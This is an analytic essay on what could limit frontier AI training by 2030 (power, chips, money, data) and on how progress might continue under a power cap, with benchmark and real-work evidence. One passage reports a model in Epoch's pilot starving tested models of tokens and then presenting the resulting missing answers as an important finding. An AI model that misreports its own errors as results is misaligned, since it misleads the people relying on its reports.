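Training on generated data works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. In other fields, a model trained on its own mistakes could get worse, so Epoch AI left generated data out of its ceiling. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. It needs problems rather than finished text, so counting the web's words is now less informative. The think tank IFP considers data unlikely to be a meaningful bottleneck before 2030. That is plausible, but data remains the least certain of the limits.

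### What forecasts of a power shortage measure

Several forecasts give a date or size for a power shortage, but few of them concern frontier training. Gartner expects data centers to use over 1,200 TWh in 2030, up from 447 TWh in 2025, but says the grid won't be able to supply everything companies want to build in the future. It expects AI servers to use 2.7 times as much electricity in 2027 as in 2025, and total use to keep growing after that. TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* presents this shortfall as a possible halt to AI advances, a much more severe outcome than Gartner forecasts.

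Gartner's figure of 290 GW for 2030 is peak capacity, as Tom's Hardware points out, while 1,200 TWh a year is an average of only 137 GW. Both figures cover all data centers, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

In an earlier forecast, Gartner (2024) predicted that a lack of power would constrain the operations of 40% of existing AI data centers by 2027. The forecast counts sites rather than computing, so a small site that has to postpone an expansion counts as much as a 1 GW campus. The prediction could therefore come true while the largest training runs continued to grow.

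The research organization RAND extrapolated the supply of chips to estimate how much power they would need if exponential growth continued. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* gives RAND's results as 68 GW for the world's AI data centers by 2027, and as much as 8 GW for a single training run by 2030. ITU also cites RAND's figure of 327 GW for all AI data centers in 2030. These figures are not forecasts of how much power will be available. The 30 GW at the end of 2025 was roughly on the path RAND projected.

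RAND (2025) also warned that AI's needs in the United States could exceed the grid's net capacity by 2030. According to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026), RAND counts plans for 300 GW of new generation, about half of it at customers' own sites. Cancelled projects, closures of old plants and unreliable output reduce that to 82 GW. Other customers will want some of the remainder, and most of the grid-connected part is in Texas. However, the shortage would be smaller if data centers reduced their use at peak times, which RAND assumes they never do.

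RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that reforms could add 92 to 297 GW by 2030. The largest part, 65 to 130 GW, would come from better rules for connecting to the grid, such as letting new plants share the connections of existing ones. Reaching 297 GW would require all four groups of reforms to achieve the top of their ranges. RAND presents these figures as ranges rather than precise forecasts.

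EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, based on existing sites, sites under construction and announced plans. The upper end is about four times today's share. But some announced projects will never open, so this too is mainly a forecast of demand.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW, or 7% of RAND's 82 GW. The country could therefore fall far short of data centers' demand for power and still have enough for the largest run, if one developer could get that much of it. A shortage would affect frontier training mainly by raising the price of that power, delaying the sites, and forcing the developer to choose between training and serving customers.

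### The limits compared

The power row below uses total data center capacity of 200 to 290 GW and the same 5% to 7.5% share as before. The chip row uses the three growth rates calculated above.

| Limit | What it allows by 2030 | How sure the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 6 to 16 GW for one developer's run, enough for about 2 to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Moderately sure of the amount, less so of the date, since waits for grid connections and turbines vary widely |
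| Chips | 15 to 110 million H100 equivalents for one run, or about 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP | Moderately sure; memory is the main doubt through 2027 and advanced logic after that |
| Money | About $190 billion would pay for a 6 GW run's sites; AI's growth to 215 GW would take about $6 trillion | Unsure, because lenders' expectations can change quickly |
| Data | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on web text alone at 500 tokens per parameter; over 10³⁰ with repetition, images, video and larger models | Very unsure, though developers have several ways around a shortage |
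| Signal time | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP | Fairly sure that it won't bind before 2030, since even the low end is 15 times the target |

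## How far could AI improve if its power stopped growing?

A developer whose power supply stops growing can still do somewhat larger training runs each year, because chips become more efficient and runs can last longer. Better training methods also let the developer get more out of each run. How much a power cap would slow AI progress depends mainly on whether those methods would keep improving.

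### A run held at 1 gigawatt

Suppose the largest training run reaches 1 GW, which the forecast by EPRI and Epoch AI puts at around the start of 2028, and then can't get any more power. With the growth that Epoch AI expects in chip efficiency (1.4-fold a year) and run length (1.1- to 1.2-fold), the computing in the largest run would grow by between

1.4 × 1.1 = 1.5-fold and 1.4 × 1.2 = 1.7-fold a year,

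compared with 4- to 5-fold on the current trend.

Algorithms are also improving, by about 3-fold a year according to EPRI's white paper. Multiplying this by the growth in computing gives the growth in effective computing, which is how much computing a run would have taken with the old methods. The table uses the middle of each range.

| After four years | No cap | Run capped at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
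| Computing in the largest run | 410 times as much | 6.7 times as much |
| Algorithmic progress | 81-fold | 81-fold |
| Effective computing | 33,000 times as much | 540 times as much |
| Power for the largest run | 61 GW | 1 GW |

The capped developer ends up with about a sixtieth of the effective computing of an uncapped one, but is only 1.6 years behind. Without a cap, effective computing grows 13.5-fold a year, so the uncapped developer would have passed the capped developer's 540-fold gain after 2.4 years.

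Even that delay is probably an overestimate, because the comparison assumes that someone could otherwise get 61 GW for one run, almost four times the top of the forecast for 2030. But growth under the cap would slow further after the four years. Runs that lasted five months in 2028 would last almost nine by 2032, and at about that length a developer does better to start later with better chips and methods than to train for longer. From then on, computing would grow only as chips became more efficient.

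### How fast training methods improve

The capped path depends most on the 3-fold figure, which is quite uncertain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated 3.5-fold a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), using data from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for software tasks that the model completes half the time.

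They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in a family share nearly the same training methods, so differences between them mostly reflect computing. The result was roughly

time horizon ∝ (effective computing)^0.454

which means that doubling the time horizon takes 2^(1/0.454) = 4.6 times as much effective computing. The time horizon of leading models had been doubling every seven months, faster than the growth in training computing could explain, and Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest to better methods.

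Their estimate includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, which older estimates left out. But it relies on only two model families, and its 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. At the low end, effective computing under the power cap would grow only about 100-fold in four years.

Measured progress also includes catching up, where developers find a cheaper way to match an ability another model already has. Distillation makes this much easier. A developer at the frontier has no better model to copy, so its methods may improve more slowly than these estimates suggest.

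Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise. McCandlish says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 50 MW for 100 days, a twentieth of the power in the example. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run. If so, a 1 GW limit on single runs would hardly affect such a developer.

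A limit on all of a developer's power would also constrain its research. Kaplan calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, generated training data and reinforcement learning all use so much of it.

### Better methods need experiments

The main objection to the 540-fold figure is that researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need power too. In 2024, final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development. If a power cap also covered the rest of that computing, algorithmic progress would probably slow.

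Whitfill and colleagues modeled this with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the training methods and E is the computing used for experiments. The constant β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a developer's computing, the growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of computing.

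Growth of 1.6-fold a year is about 32% as fast as growth of 4.5-fold on a logarithmic scale. If growth in all of a developer's computing slowed by that much, algorithmic progress would drop from 3-fold to 1.4-fold a year. Effective computing would then take four years to grow 27-fold, compared with 15 months on the current trend.

| | Yearly growth in effective computing | Time for the time horizon to double |
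|---|---|---|
| No cap | 13.5-fold | 7 months |
| Cap on the largest run only | 4.8-fold | 12 months |
| All computing slowed equally | 2.3-fold | 22 months |

The last row assumes that only computing power limits research, so adding researchers doesn't help. Whitfill and colleagues make this assumption in their main model but call it contestable. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without needing more chips.

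### Could AI researchers make up for it?

The usual reply to this objection is that AI systems now do part of the research. Whitfill and colleagues also give a version of their model that includes labor. Based on an estimate for OpenAI, it gives labor about two thirds of the weight in finding better methods and computing one third. In that version, halving the growth of computing slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because they assume OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its computing has grown.

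AI could increase research labor much faster than hiring can. With the same constants, if computing for experiments grows 4.5-fold a year and research staff grows 1.6-fold, algorithms improve 2.2-fold a year. If computing for experiments grew only 1.4-fold, in line with chip efficiency, progress would fall to 1.5-fold. Keeping it at 2.2-fold would require the total research labor of people and AI systems to grow 2.8-fold a year, which seems achievable for a while if AI systems can do the work of researchers.

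But AI systems that do research run on chips, so they compete with experiments for the same power. The calculation also assumes that more thinking can replace experiments. Some questions about training large models may be answerable only by training one, in which case additional researchers would mostly be waiting for results.

Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models' scores on a test of reproducing research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. Ben Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

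The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's assessors thought Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. If algorithmic progress permanently doubled in speed, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, effective computing would grow about 14.5-fold a year (1.6 × 9) even with the cap on the largest run, slightly faster than the current trend without a cap.

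Outsiders can't check METR's judgment, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. The forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers one, arguing that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by about as much in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI agents doing research, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. If Anthropic's speedup has the same cause as OpenAI's, it is a one-time gain from a new training method, not a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

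Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power. Several years of such data would show whether methods can keep improving when computing power for experiments grows more slowly.

### How many years of delay?

Whitfill and colleagues also used their main model to make a forecast. They took OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing, reported by The Information in 2025, and assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030. On this path, computing keeps growing at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They compared the results with a simple continuation of the trend.

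| Task the AI can complete | Delay caused by the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One week, half the time | 2 years |
| One month, half the time | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month, 80% of the time | 7 years |
| One week, half the time, with diminishing returns | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. The last row uses a variant of the model in which each further increase in computing lengthens the time horizon by less. The time horizons of the largest models in the two families fell below the straight line, which gives some support for this variant, although correcting for inefficient ratios of training text to parameters removed part of the shortfall. Whitfill and colleagues describe the forecast as primarily illustrative.

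These dates already look late. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the time horizon of models from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every 3.5 months, twice as fast as the trend behind the forecast. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Reaching a working month, about 170 hours, would take about 3.4 more doublings. AI would get there in the spring of 2027 if each doubling took 3.5 months, or in the spring of 2028 if each took seven. Either date would be before most of the projected slowdown, so the delay to one-month tasks would be much shorter than four years. The earlier reasoning would still apply to longer tasks and higher reliability.

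### When a test runs out of room

A power cap would matter less if AI's abilities were about to level off anyway. People who expect a plateau often say that AI is "saturating", a word they use to mean that models reach the maximum score on a test, that each additional unit of computing brings a smaller gain, or that useful improvement ends.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is an example of a test with little room left to measure improvement. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

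Test scores have to flatten near 100%, even if the models improve as fast as ever. If a model starts with a score of 5% and its odds of solving a problem grow 6-fold every year, its score rises to 24%, 65%, 92% and then 99%. It gains 41 points in the second year and only 7 in the fourth, though its odds grow 6-fold in both. A flat line at the top of a chart is therefore weak evidence that the models have stopped improving.

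Tests that are too easy also make rapid progress harder to see. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR describe this problem for abilities that matter to AI research. METR's 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview was already near the upper end of what the group could measure without new tasks.

### Why steady gains can need exponentially more computing

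Diminishing returns are built into the scaling of language models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the part of a model's loss that training can remove roughly follows a power law if methods stay fixed:

removable loss = k × C^(−a)

where C is computing and k and a are constants. Suppose a is 0.05. Ten times as much computing multiplies the removable loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, a reduction of 11%. The next 11% takes ten times as much again, so a developer that used 1 unit of computing needs 10, then 100, then 1,000. Cutting the removable loss in half takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much.

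Time horizons also follow a power law. Whitfill and colleagues put the exponent at 0.454, so ten times as much effective computing makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The same increase in computing can therefore look like a small gain on one scale and a large one on another. But because the exponent is below 1, each additional FLOP lengthens the time horizon by less than the one before.

AI can keep improving despite diminishing returns as long as computing grows exponentially or methods improve quickly enough to compensate. But diminishing returns make progress vulnerable to a cap on power, because adding the same amount of computing each year would bring smaller and smaller gains.

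The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows the same pattern. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. The amount of computing used for training meanwhile grew 4- to 5-fold a year, so each equal gain in score came with a larger increase in computing than the last. The index's scale is arbitrary, however, so a straight line doesn't prove that the usefulness of AI is also rising in a straight line.

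### Are the returns getting worse?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the cost of using AI agents is also rising exponentially, and that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as a person. If AI can do longer tasks only because developers spend more and more on each attempt, progress would stall once attempts became too expensive.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. One reader proposed a test that compares how fast the cost of a task doubles with how fast the time horizon doubles. If both double every 3.5 months, an hour's worth of human work costs the same as before. Each hour of work becomes more expensive only if the cost doubles faster than the time horizon.

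Measurements fall between the two positions. Gundlach and colleagues found that higher spending was associated with about half of the progress on GPQA's science questions, but less than a fifth of the progress on software repair. Ord's concern applies most to a model's first success at a hard task, because the price of a given ability then falls several-fold a year. A power shortage could lengthen the wait between that first success and a cheaper version, because fewer customers could afford the first one.

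New data from December 2026 make it possible to check whether pretraining itself has stalled. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published the loss of Anthropic's models since 2023 alongside their scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. 机器之心 lists the values:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | not given |
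| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Neither the loss nor the index shows a slowdown, although most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs were modest in size. The loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months to February 2025 and by 0.042 in the next 21 months among released models, or 0.054 if the internal model is included. The released models' index rose by about 22 points a year between February 2025 and June 2026, and by about 23 a year from then to November.

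Loss alone would have been a misleading measure of AI progress in 2024, because models can improve rapidly while loss stays flat. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, but their index scores differ by more than 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal losses, but their scores are 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, and Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this later stage of training.

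OpenAI's figures changed more abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. The two companies use different test data, so their losses aren't comparable.

Future gains may not keep pace with the sevenfold acceleration. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the research accumulated over that time all at once, with spare computing power available. That would make much of the acceleration a one-time catch-up. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having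 little test data. Even on the less favorable readings, pretraining improved in 2026.

Broader measures mostly show acceleration too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI reports that one of four measures, based on the unusual programming tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The steady progress on WeirdML suggests that some of the acceleration elsewhere came from training on particular kinds of tasks.

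### Is useful improvement ending?

Tests of paid work give the most direct evidence of how useful AI is. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice Claude Opus 4.8's score. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

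The increase is useful, but some of it came from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, rather than from larger training runs. A score of 41.3% also means the AI's work fell short on most projects.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried to automate its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye graded models on tasks such as designing charts and planning research, using the standards that apply to employees. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

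The mistakes were often failures of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Someone who understands the work has to spend time looking for such errors.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November trial met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts.

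Data from inside AI companies suggest that benchmarks exaggerate how long AI can work reliably. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. For the same models, and for tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

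Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew from June to October 2026, though much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. His evidence weighs against the fastest forecasts but doesn't show that useful improvement is ending.

When a model is almost reliable enough for a task, a small improvement can also suddenly change how the work is done. A person still has to find the remaining errors if the model meets 90% of the criteria, but the model can take over the task once it meets them all. Epoch AI dropped one chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.
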